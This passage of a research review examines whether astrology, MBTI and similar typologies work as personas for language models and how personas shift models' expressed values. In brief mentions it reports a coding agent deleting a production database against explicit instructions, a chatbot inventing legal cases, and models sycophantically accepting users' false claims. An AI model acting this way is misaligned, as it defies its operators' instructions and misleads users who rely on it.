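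Lu et al. also asked 17,373 of the participants whether they believed in astrological signs, and 55% said yes. Even among these believers, the sign did not predict personality, which seems to conflict with self-attribution. Believing in a sign may not be enough to change people's answers unless something reminds them of it. The question about belief came at the end, so the only reminder while people described themselves was a request for their birth date. Lu et al. add that Western signs became popular in China only recently and may not have had time to influence people's behavior.

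Other samples give similar results. In a social media post, the psychologist Chopik (2025) reported that zodiac signs explained less than 0.1% of the variation in Big Five scores among 324,929 people. Joshanloo (2024), in *The sun's position at birth is unrelated to subjective well-being*, found that the signs of 12,791 Americans predicted their well-being no better than a random number from 1 to 12. Lu et al. also found no significant differences between signs in the performance ratings of 32,878 employees at a Chinese company, whose managers had rated them for reasons unrelated to the study.

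None of these studies used a Schwartz questionnaire, but one included political views and religiousness, which are closer to values than extraversion is. Clearer Thinking's *Can astrological sun signs (or zodiac signs) predict facts about people's lives?* (2024) tested whether sun signs helped to predict 37 facts about 308 Americans, and found that they helped with none. Big Five scores from the same people helped to predict 22. When the researchers gave everyone a random sign and repeated the analysis, the random signs appeared to predict one fact. A sample of 308 people is too small to rule out tiny effects, but a tiny effect would not justify giving every Scorpio persona a different set of values.

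### Why inaccurate descriptions seem accurate

Even if signs reveal nothing about character, many people recognise themselves in their horoscopes. One reason is that people readily accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them the same description, presented as an individual result. He had taken most of it from an astrology book sold at newsstands. It told them, for example, that they wanted other people to like them and tended to be critical of themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy at 4.26 on average.

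This is the Barnum effect. The description was accurate in a sense, because most of its statements are true of almost everyone, but the students mistakenly thought it distinguished them from other people. *Belief in Astrology* (French, Fowler and colleagues, 1991) discusses the effect as one of the best-known explanations for why people who have their horoscopes cast usually find them accurate.

The Barnum effect also makes accuracy ratings a poor way to compare a valid test with an invalid one. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students tried to tell their own personality profile from a false one. They did better than chance with profiles from a Big Five questionnaire but not with those from astrological charts, yet their accuracy ratings showed the Barnum effect for both. The Big Five result also helps with the problem Carlson left open, because it shows that people can sometimes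 recognise an accurate description of themselves. As with MBTI descriptions, though, this recognition is only modest evidence for the questionnaire, because the students had supplied the answers themselves.

Practitioners can be misled in the same way as their clients. Dean and Kelly describe how the psychologist Ray Hyman read palms as a teenager and came to believe in palmistry because clients praised his readings. He then told people the opposite of what their palms were supposed to mean, and they praised those readings just as much. Dean got the same result when he reversed the meaning of birth charts.

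People are also more likely to believe a prediction if it is favourable. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people answer questions about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Each person then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, an astrological analysis and a personality analysis. Lee assigned half of the participants to receive favourable predictions and half to receive unfavourable ones. Those who received favourable predictions rated them as more valid, reliable, useful and personal.

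People who believed the astrological predictions more also tended to believe the AI and personality predictions more. Lee calls this trust "rational superstition" and suggests that it comes more from intuition than from critical evaluation. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because some people may give high ratings to everything. Participants' style of thinking had no significant effect on belief, although Lee had expected more reflective people to find the AI predictions more credible than the astrological and personality ones. The effect of favourable predictions is stronger evidence, because Lee assigned them at random. If a chatbot adapts to a user's sign and the user says that it understands them well, the reason may only be that the chatbot flattered them.

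### What a Tarot card can reveal

Controlled tests of Tarot are much rarer than tests of astrology. But if the order of a shuffled deck doesn't depend on who shuffles it, the card drawn contains no information about that person for even a skilled reader to find.

A Tarot reader may still describe a client well through cold reading, which means picking up clues from the client's age, clothes, voice and reactions. A fair test would have to keep the reader and client apart. The reader would write readings for several people, and each person would try to pick out their own, as Carlson's volunteers did with their chart readings. The test would also need to show that the same people could recognise a description of themselves known to be accurate.

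Agreement between Tarot readers would not show that the cards reveal a person's character. Two readers who see the Hermit may both say that the client values solitude because both have learned that meaning for the card. They would say the same if the client had drawn the card by accident or if it belonged to somebody else.

Some Tarot readers would reply that the draw isn't random, or that the cards only help them use a psychic ability. Many astrologers make a similar claim about birth charts. Dean and Kelly found that astrologers who claim to use psychic ability do no better in tests than those who don't. This finding isn't direct evidence about Tarot readers, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better.

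### A classifier trained on invented people

In *From Astronomy to Astrology*, Samantaray, Fluhrer and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier to predict a personality label from a person's zodiac sign and some irrelevant details. The classifiers performed at or near chance, and they did about as well when the researchers shuffled the labels to remove any real connection between sign and personality.

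But the people in the dataset were invented. Samantaray and colleagues made a list of 100 common traits and linked each sign to ten of them, deliberately giving different signs some of the same traits. The classifiers could only find patterns the researchers had put into the data. If the researchers had linked each sign to a single trait of its own, the same classifiers would have scored almost perfectly, which would not have been evidence for astrology either.

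The paper concludes that zodiac signs do not provide reliable information about human behaviour. The conclusion is correct, but the experiment doesn't support it. The result shows only that these classifiers could not predict a person's label from their sign in data built this way. Samantaray and colleagues call the paper "a humorous academic exercise" and posted it two days before April Fools' Day, so it would be unfair to judge it as a serious test of astrology.

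The shuffled labels are still a sensible control, for the same reason as the shuffled birthdays in the BaZi test. But even with real people, a chance-level score would show only that the classifier found no usable pattern in that sample. A weak connection could go undetected in a small sample, so the study of 173,709 people by Lu et al. is much better evidence.

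## Must a typology be valid for people to work as a persona for a model?

Zodiac signs don't predict people's character. But researchers who tell a model to play a Scorpio aren't making a claim about real Scorpios, so they can reasonably ask why it matters that astrology is false.

### The case for using an invalid typology

Many objections to these typologies concern how well they measure people, but assigning a persona to a model doesn't involve measuring anyone. People can get a different MBTI type when they retake the test, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to recruit INTJs, but a prompt can assign the type INTJ every time.

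A type label such as "INFP" can also replace several sentences of character description, because models were trained on so much text about these types. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), researchers brought out different personas by removing some of a model's internal connections, then asked each version for its MBTI type and what that type is like. The INFP version described itself as introspective, idealistic and compassionate, with a rich inner world, strong values and a tendency to take time to trust people.

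A character doesn't have to be a real kind of person. An actor can play a vampire well or badly, even though vampires don't exist, because the audience shares an idea of what vampires are like.

*Computer Interfaces to Organizations* (Pinhanez, 2017) applied this reasoning to astrology. Pinhanez, a researcher at IBM, wanted designers to give an organisation's website a consistent personality, and argued that the zodiac, without its predictions and birth dates, is a handy set of twelve archetypes that many people already know. A team could agree that "This website should be a Virgo", meaning that visitors should find it nurturing, patient, pragmatic, loving, methodical, dedicated and flexible. The archetypes are simple enough that designers and engineers can all keep the same one in mind. Pinhanez didn't test the idea, but a team could do so by asking visitors whether the site seemed patient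 and methodical, without studying people born under Virgo.

A model can also play a type without claiming anything false. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. Role-play doesn't break them, because both sides know that the model is not giving its own view. Anthropic also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context is clear and the user can always ask Claude whether it does.

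### What a researcher can conclude

This defence is sound as far as it goes. How far it goes depends on the conclusion that a researcher draws from the results.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | If the typology is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the stereotype | Its description of the type matches the one people share | Can still be true |
| The model can change its expressed values on request | Its value scores move towards the persona's description, compared with the same model without a persona | Can still be true |
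| The model would serve or represent real people of that type | Its answers match those of real people of that type, who differ from everyone else | Fails |

A model can learn a typology's stereotypes even if they are false, just as a student can learn Greek myths without believing them. Changing values on request is harder, but it doesn't require the typology to be accurate about real people either. If a Scorpio description stresses power and the model's power score rises, the model has followed the description, even if real Scorpios don't value power more than other people do.

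The conclusion about real people fails because an invalid typology gives the model no real differences between types to match. Suppose people of every sign rate tradition at 4 on average, and a model with no persona also rates it at 4. The model rates it at 5 when told to play a Taurus and at 2 when told to play an Aquarius. It has adopted two distinct personas, as instructed, but its ratings are one point too high for real Tauruses and two points too low for real Aquarians. It would have represented both groups better by ignoring the sign. An evaluation that rewards changing ratings with the persona would give its worst score to a model that ignored the sign.

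The same typology can therefore be harmless in one use and misleading in another. BaZi is a good source of characters for a game, but Zheng and colleagues also used it to predict events in celebrities' lives, and whether BaZi is true matters for those predictions.

MBTI is an intermediate case. Its scales overlap with four of the Big Five traits, so an INTJ persona may resemble real INTJs in some ways, such as being less outgoing than average. The overlap gives some basis for how sociable the persona is, but not for its views on loyalty or power.

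One good objection is that people who tell a chatbot they are Scorpios reveal something about themselves, if only that they know their sign and think it worth mentioning. They may enjoy answers that refer to it, and a model that gives such answers serves a real preference. But a preference for talking about astrology doesn't show that the user has a Scorpio's supposed values, and signs fail to predict personality even among people who believe in them.

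### Reciting a stereotype without endorsing it

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a misconception, includes the question "What personality do Libras have?" *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) prints the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave to four prompts in turn.

The first prompt cast the model as an educator and asked for detailed background. The model described Libras as diplomatic, sociable, fair-minded, sometimes indecisive and fond of art and fashion, but added that "astrology lacks scientific validation". The next prompt asked whether science had proven a single answer, and the model called astrology a complex and nuanced system that also considers moon and rising signs. Cast as a critical professor, it objected that claims about Libras lack empirical support. Its final answer combined the stereotype with a warning that the claims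 are unproven.

Other models have answered in similar ways. In *REAL* (2025), a Qwen model that researchers had steered towards truthful answers called Libras balanced, fair and social, but added that personality varies widely regardless of sign. An answer in *NegativePrompt* (2024) lists the organised, cautious and cooperative traits that a popular Japanese theory associates with type A blood, then explains that the theory has no scientific support. In *Truth Forest* (2023), by contrast, a steered model answered the Libra question by rejecting the idea, without describing Libras.

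Reciting the stereotype is therefore no sign that a model treats it as true, and a model that declines to recite it may still have learned it well. Testing whether a model has learned the stereotype also requires different scoring from testing whether it treats the stereotype as true. A description of the Libra stereotype alone would be correct in a test of whether the model can play a Libra, but wrong on TruthfulQA, where the reference answer is that signs are not correlated with personality.

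The disclaimer doesn't guarantee that the model will treat users well, either. A model could reject astrology when asked about it and still let the sign in a user's profile influence its advice. Researchers would have to test the advice to find out.

### Virgos in China

People, too, can share a detailed but inaccurate stereotype. Lu et al. found no link between astrological sign and personality or job performance in large samples. They also studied what people in China believe about the signs and how people act on those beliefs.

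Translators gave the Western signs Chinese names made from everyday words, such as "gold bull" for Taurus and "virgin" for Virgo. When 518 people described the personalities of the signs they knew best, words meaning "critical" made up 46% of the adjectives for Virgo and words meaning "germophobic" another 35%. They described Tauruses as conscientious and stubborn, like a bull, but also as materialistic, which Lu et al. attribute to the word "gold" in the name. Of the same group, 72.8% agreed that a person's sign influences their personality.

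To test whether the name matters, Lu et al. showed 388 people who knew little about astrology the profile of a 28-year-old Virgo. The profiles were identical except for the name of the sign. Half of the people saw the usual name, which means "virgin", and half saw the name astronomers use, which means "royal chamber lady". Using the astronomers' name raised the average agreeableness rating from 3.73 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 6.

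The stereotype also affects how people treat Virgos. Lu et al. put three profiles of the same man on a Chinese dating app, with the same photo, nickname and age but different signs. Each profile spent three days in each of three cities. The Leo received 41 likes, the Libra 46 and the Virgo 15. These are small numbers from a single photo, and the app may have shown some profiles more often than others, but the Virgo came last in every city.

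The hiring experiments are stronger evidence. Lu et al. asked 823 employed people to read a job applicant's résumé and rate from 1 to 6 how willing they would be to hire him. Some saw a birth date of 20 September followed by the word "Virgo", and others saw the date alone. Willingness to hire averaged 4.77 with the word and 5.08 without it. Over 90% of those who saw only the date did not identify the sign, so the label lowered the ratings. A Libra label had no such effect. The effect also appeared among 351 human resources professionals, who gave a Virgo 4.28 and a Leo 4.55. About 40% of them said they discuss applicants' signs with colleagues at least somewhat frequently.

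These differences are modest, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but unjustified, because Virgos do their jobs as well as anyone else.

If a model trained on Chinese text plays a critical, fussy Virgo, or marks down a Virgo's job application, it has learned the stereotype correctly and would agree with many of the people in these experiments. But it would still be wrong about Virgos. The model may have learned the stereotype much as the participants did. In a separate survey of 508 people, 90% said they had learned about the signs from social media and other websites, and only 39% mentioned personal experience.

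Even if a stereotype is false, a model that reproduces it may accurately predict how people who hold it will react. For example, a researcher could use such a model to predict how Chinese recruiters will react to the word "Virgo", then check the predictions against real recruiters. The persona would then represent the recruiter and provide no evidence about the applicant.

Lu et al. also argue that a groundless stereotype could shape reality over time if people keep rejecting Virgos as partners and employees. Even then, a person's sign would be evidence of how others had treated them, and we would need further evidence to conclude that this treatment had changed their values.

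The Chinese results also weaken part of the case for type labels, which relies on everyone sharing the same stereotype. The Virgo that Pinhanez had in mind is patient, loving and flexible, while the Chinese Virgo is critical and obsessed with germs. A model might play either one, perhaps depending on the language of the prompt. Nor does every culture have such strong opinions about the signs. Asked which sign society views most negatively, 59% of the 495 Americans in another survey were unsure, and the most popular answer, Cancer, got under 8%. (This is only indirect evidence, because the survey didn't ask Americans to describe each sign.)

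If a typology is valid, researchers can settle a disagreement about what a type is like by studying people of that type. They can't do this for Virgo, because real Virgos are no more patient or critical than anyone else. A researcher who wants a particular kind of Virgo persona therefore has to write the description.

### What data about real people would add

Researchers who want to represent people of a given type need answers from such people. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which investigates how personas affect models' judgements of hate speech, includes a survey that collected such answers. Respondents read 20 texts from an existing dataset, ten labelled as hate speech and ten as merely offensive, and decided whether each was hate speech. They gave their MBTI type only after judging all the texts, which reduces the risk of self-attribution.

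Human retest error also affects the target, because the target comes from people who report their own types. If some of them would get a different type on a retest, any real differences between the groups will look smaller than they are.

A model can't work out how to serve someone from a trait alone, even a valid one. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of stereotypes in AI advice to autistic users, includes a dilemma about whether to go to a social event. The researchers didn't know in advance whether models would suggest that introverted users stay at home or encourage them to go, on the grounds that introverts need to make more effort to build social connections. Models told introverted users to skip the event more often than they told extraverted users to. Psychologists can measure introversion well, but neither piece of advice follows from it. To learn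 which advice is better, researchers would have to find out what the users wanted and how things went afterwards.

### Archetypes taken from fictional characters

If personas are only characters, researchers could use a system that describes characters well and makes no claims about people. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used such a system to describe 22 models.

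Their system rests on an online personality quiz. According to *Ousiometrics* (2021), people had rated 2,000 characters from 341 books, films and television series on 464 pairs of opposite traits, giving more than 70 million ratings. Researchers then used singular value decomposition, which finds a few combined scales that capture as much of the variation in a large table as possible. The three main scales run from Fool to Hero, from Angel to Demon, and from Traditionalist to Adventurer. Heroes are powerful, capable and purposeful, while Demons are dangerous, corrupt and arrogant. The scales are separate, so a brilliant villain can score high as both Hero and Demon. Although the names sound like Tarot cards, each scale is a matter of degree and summarises how audiences rated the characters.

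Prama and colleagues asked each model to rate its own typical behaviour from 0 to 100 on every pair, with a separate prompt for each. They rescaled the ratings to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and calculated

*y* = *U*ᵀ*x*

where *x* is the list of 464 ratings, *U* holds the weights that define the scales, and *y* is the model's position on the six scales (the three above and three minor ones).

In their self-descriptions, most of the commercial models were Heroes and Angels. GPT-5.0's closest matches included Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing assistant in *The Good Place*. Qwen2.5-32B was a mixture of Fool and Demon, and its matches included Macbeth.

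They also checked whether each model's ratings were related to one another as those of fictional characters are. Characters whom audiences see as introverted, for example, usually seem reserved too. For each model, the researchers used the correlations found among fictional characters to predict every rating from the other 463. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was between 0.76 and 0.87 for the twelve models they class as closed-source and between −0.03 and 0.49 for the ten they class as open-source.

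The size of this gap is hard to interpret. Prama and colleagues say in one passage that they ran all the ratings at temperature 1, and in another that they ran the closed models at 0. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, so if only the open models ran at 1, that alone would make their ratings noisier. The closed group also includes DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public and which scored 0.77, so openness itself can't explain the gap.

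The label "human-like" for the more consistent profiles is based on how audiences see fictional characters. Writers usually make heroes and villains easier to read than real people. A high score shows that a model described itself as a coherent character, but the traits in that description might not go together the same way in people.

The self-ratings may not match the models' behaviour either, as Prama and colleagues warn. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable, and most as careful. Yet lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT invented. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, against explicit instructions. These incidents justify the warning, but they are individual cases, and the study didn't test whether the models that rated themselves as more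 careful behaved more carefully.

The models in this study rated themselves without playing anyone, so the results don't show how well they adopt a persona. But the audience's ratings of fictional characters could serve as the answer key that zodiac personas lack. A researcher could tell a model to play Macbeth, collect the 464 ratings again, and check whether they had moved closer to the audience's ratings of him. This would measure something like adaptation gain with a fictional character as the target, although only some of the traits, such as being altruistic or egalitarian, have much to do with values.

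## Do assigned personas change the values a model expresses?

Personas can change a model's answers to a values questionnaire, often by a lot. They affect its moral judgements and its replies to realistic requests less consistently. Most of the evidence comes from personas built from demographic details, fictional characters or named values, so it supports only indirect conclusions about MBTI or zodiac personas.

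### Too rigid or too unstable?

Two studies from 2024 gave nearly opposite reasons to doubt personas. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found that personas barely changed some values. They gave each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 personas with randomly chosen traits such as age, sex, income, religion and country. The models answered the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

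On average, about 60% of a model's responses fell on a single answer option. Lee and colleagues measured this concentration with an "inertia index",

*I* = 1 − *H*/log₂ 6

where *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if the answers spread evenly. It averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity.

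It is unclear how much of this is rigidity. One of the harm items is about hurting a defenceless animal, which few people of any background would defend. Lee and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without a persona, but not with the answers of real people, which might be just as concentrated. They also found that three separate sets of 200 personas gave almost identical average results (correlations of about 0.99), and concluded that the bias lies in the models. But the averages of large random samples would be similar even if each persona had a strong effect.

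The random details also made some odd characters. One is a 33-year-old born in Macao and living in Italy, who runs a farm and has the highest income level but no education beyond early childhood. A model has little basis for guessing what this person values.

When a persona detail suggested a value, the models' scores on that value changed. Lee and colleagues broke down the results by persona detail for three models. In those models, the average tradition score was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a large effect on tradition (1.42 standard deviations) and a much smaller one on universalism (0.32). The persona's sex had almost no effect on any value.

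In the other study, the characters' values changed too easily. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real-world personas. In each role, a model chatted briefly about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem, then answered the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. If Gandalf is more benevolent than another character after a chat about grammar, he should still be more benevolent after one about chess. The researchers ranked the characters on each value after each topic and correlated the rankings across topics.

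The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an average correlation of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real-world personas. The correlation was 0.57 for children retested after two years and 0.66 for 20-year-olds retested after eight. The characters' order therefore changed more after an unrelated chat than people's order did after two or eight years.

As chats grew longer, Mixtral's correlation for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Each character still ranked the ten values in a fairly stable order, but the characters became more alike. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models to be assistants causes this drift. If so, the two studies may have found the same tendency, since a model that keeps returning to its default values will express similar values under different personas and drift from an assigned persona's values during a long chat.

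These models are old, and later work has found that some personas have large effects. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) also used the moral foundations questionnaire, and averaged the scores across models. One persona raised the scores for authority and purity, another raised those for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered nearly every score. The researchers picked these three because their effects were large, so they don't show how much a typical persona changes the scores.

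### Naming the value

The most reliable way to change a model's value scores is to tell it which value to hold. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompts on six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. One prompt gave no persona. The others gave a name, a few demographic details, a short character sketch that the model had written, or a "value anchor", which described a person by what they value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Each model answered the 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each prompt.

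The researchers tested whether the models' values were related to each other as they are in people. They used the correlations between values to place all nineteen on a flat map, with values that rise and fall together close to each other. In people, the values roughly form Schwartz's circle. They then measured the distance between each model's map and one based on 53,472 people. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

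| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| No persona | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic details | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Character sketch | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

The anchor named only one value, but most models also scored its neighbours on the circle high and the opposite values low, so they must have learned how the values relate to one another. This does not show that any single persona resembles a real person, because the map describes a whole population. The anchors also came from another questionnaire about the same nineteen values, so the prompt already contained the answers to some of the items in slightly different words.

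*Teaching Values to Machines* extended the idea to other questionnaires. Each prompt named and described one of the ten basic values, as in "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". Seven models then answered questions about donating, helping others, everyday behaviour and the Big Five. The researchers correlated the values with these answers and compared the correlations with those from human studies. Agreement averaged between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on the model. This is good evidence that a model can work out what else a power-seeking person would say, but the study measured behaviour only through questionnaire answers.

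In a further test, the models were given not the name of a value but a values questionnaire filled in by a model with that value. Average agreement with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Some models inferred the values from the answers nearly as well as they followed the direct instruction, but others could not. A persona that only hints at its values may therefore have very different effects on different models.

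### Moral judgements and false claims

Researchers can test a persona's effect by having a model judge particular dilemmas instead of describing itself in a questionnaire. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 quarrels on which human judges had disagreed, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B rated who was to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the others), while playing 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and Big Five traits.

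Ideology and personality traits had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most and libertarian-left personas least. Social class made no significant difference for GPT-4o. In every model except Qwen, the average for each group stayed below 3, so the groups differed only in how much they blamed the author. GPT-4o without a persona also averaged below 3, at 2.86.

This resembles the inertia that Lee and colleagues found, but it applies only to group averages. The average for 60-year-olds, for example, combines personas of every ideology and personality. Many individual personas must have blamed the others, because Liu and colleagues found enough disagreements to stage debates of up to five rounds between pairs of opposed personas. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, so some personas held to their first judgement less firmly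 than others.

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model corrects a user who confidently states a falsehood, a behaviour less closely tied to values. Failing to correct the user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite on twenty false claims each, with no persona, with a persona high in one of the Big Five traits, and with a sceptical persona.

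Claude went along with 15% of the claims in every condition except high neuroticism, where the rate was 20%. Nova's rate was 30% without a persona, between 35% and 50% with the trait personas, and 5% with the sceptic persona. The researchers conclude that Claude has an "alignment floor" that makes personas safe, and that Nova doesn't have one.

Twenty claims are too few to draw that conclusion from the contrast between the models. Claude's 15% is three answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. On Nova, the *p*-value is 0.17 for the rise from 30% to 50% with the extraverted persona and 0.046 for the fall to 5% with the sceptic. Both are one-tailed, so even the second is weak evidence. The researchers put more weight on Nova doing worse with all five trait personas, which they say would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. That calculation treats the five comparisons as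 independent, but they all use the same control, so a few lucky answers without a persona could have produced the whole pattern.

Even if larger tests confirmed the result, it would not show that Claude's values stay fixed under a persona, because a model can play a character who cares about tradition and still correct a false claim.

### Being someone, helping someone and predicting someone

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond when they play a person from a country such as Jordan, answer a user from that country or predict what a person from that country would say. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey in the local language for thirteen countries. The survey has asked people in many countries about religion, politics, work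 and family.

The prompts differed by one sentence, which in English was "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The researchers measured how far the model's answer moved from its answer to the plain English question, and how much closer it came to the answers of real people in that country (adaptation gain). The largest possible distance is 1.

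| Model | Helping: movement, gain | Being: movement, gain | Predicting: movement, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.261, 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.209, 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.238, 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169, −0.007 | 0.216, 0.020 | 0.255, 0.034 |

Every model's answers shifted least when it was told where the user was from and most when it made a prediction. The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the shifts. Claude's answers shifted about 40% further when it was predicting than when it was helping, but came no closer to the real answers.

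Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the range of answers from a whole country. Still, the best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers only from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini improved slightly more, but its gain is less impressive than it looks because it gave no usable answer to 21% of the prediction questions.

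The models did best on religion and worst on subjects such as trust in institutions and fair elections. They also did better for countries whose answers differ sharply from the models' defaults, such as Jordan and Egypt. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen's default answers were closer to the real answers than its predictions were. The models seem to reproduce the broad contrasts between countries but to exaggerate when only a small adjustment is needed.

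The three prompts could reasonably give different results. "I am from Jordan" tells the model something about the user, but the question still asks for the model's own view. A model that gives the same answer hasn't necessarily failed, because a good adviser can respect a client's religion without professing it. If the model changes its view, this could be tact or flattery. This seems to happen to some extent in real use, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites evidence that the values a model expresses partly mirror the user's.

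Helping a user also depends on what they want done. The method in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* first selects the values in a user's profile that matter for the request, then adapts the reply to them. It also scores the reply's logical quality, since a reply could match the user's values and still be badly reasoned. A survey answer can't show whether a model selects the relevant values, adapts its reply to them, or reasons well.

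A model playing a Jordanian has to speak in the first person as one character, although Jordanians disagree with one another. It may choose a typical Jordanian or a more colourful one, and its training may make it reluctant to voice some opinions as its own. A model asked for a prediction avoids that conflict, because it can say that most people in a country hold a view without holding it itself. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they suggest that the prediction prompt gives the model a different task.

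The wording of an evaluation can change its conclusion. Plastic Labs asked models to role-play a user in order to predict the user's opinions. The models might have scored differently if the prompt had asked only for a prediction.

### Situations instead of characters

The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changed the model's circumstances instead of its identity. It gave 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models in 625 imagined situations, which varied in the state of the economy, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers marked each question as counting for or against particular Schwartz values and converted the answers into ten scores.

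Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most with the situation, and universalism and benevolence shifted least. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that personas do little to change concern about harm and fairness. Most models' starting values also differed more from those of the closest national population than the two most different national populations differ from each other.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe models as combining "swing" (answers that fluctuate) with "rigidity" (stances that resist correction). Their first demonstration of rigidity is weak evidence about values, because it shows GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeating the same wrong answer when asked to predict the emoji in a tweet.

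Their later experiments suggest that values are fairly easy to change with a prompt. For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, they tried to predict which method would shift each of the ten values with the fewest resources. The options were a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, further training or training from scratch. When they checked the predictions on other data, 14 of the 20 were right. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting "a prompt" would have done better than their method. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in Llama.

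In the study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, tradition changed a lot with a persona's religion. The studies used different models and questions, but their prompts may also explain the contrast. Being Orthodox is an obvious reason to value tradition, whereas an economic crisis or a strict hierarchy is not.

### Questions that reveal what they measure

Most of these results depend on the model's answers to questions whose purpose is easy to guess. For example, a person who agrees that they have "a forgiving nature" is plainly describing themselves as agreeable. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by comparing standard questionnaires with realistic requests for help or advice, such as whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

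Each of the 104 requests came with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had also answered values and personality questionnaires. If the ratings of a reply correlated with a value at more than 0.3, the researchers linked the reply to that value. Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each model was to write each reply. For each value *c*, the score was

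score(*c*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ log *P*(*r* | request)

where *R* is the set of replies linked to that value. The model never had to describe itself.

Models could tell which values were being measured much more easily from the questionnaire items than from the realistic replies. When asked whether an item measured a given value, they averaged an F1 of 0.68 on the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and 0.10 on the replies. The two methods also ranked a model's values differently, with an average correlation of 0.31 between the rankings, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire.

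Song and colleagues gave seven models eight demographic personas: male, female, aged 20 to 39, aged 80 or over, left-wing, right-wing, and with or without a university education. They compared the resulting changes in ten values with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey.

| Measure | Shifts in the same direction as in people | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item questionnaire | 62 of 80 | 0.67 |
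| 21-item questionnaire | 55 of 80 | 0.71 |
| Probability of realistic replies | 40 of 80 | 0.37 |
| Real people | – | 0.20 |

On the questionnaires, the personas usually shifted values in the right direction but exaggerated the differences more than threefold. In the realistic replies, the direction was right only half the time, no better than guessing. For example, the right-wing persona moved towards the values of real right-wing people on the questionnaires but away from them in the replies.

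A likely explanation is that the model associates the persona with a stereotype and the question with a value, then combines the two. If it is told to be 80 years old and asked about respecting customs, the expected answer is obvious. The age is much less useful for working out how to reply to somebody's problem with a friend. Easily recognised questions would also help explain why value anchors work so well.

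Replies shifted by 0.37 on average under personas, but not in a consistent direction, so Song and colleagues go too far when they conclude that personas leave the probability of replies "unchanged". The measure may partly explain the lack of a consistent direction. A correlation of 0.3 means that a value explains only 9% of the variation in how people rated a reply, so even a model with steady values might show no clear pattern. As described in the paper, the method also links a reply to a value when the two have a strong negative correlation. Unless the researchers reversed the scores of those replies, they averaged replies that express a value with replies that go against it.

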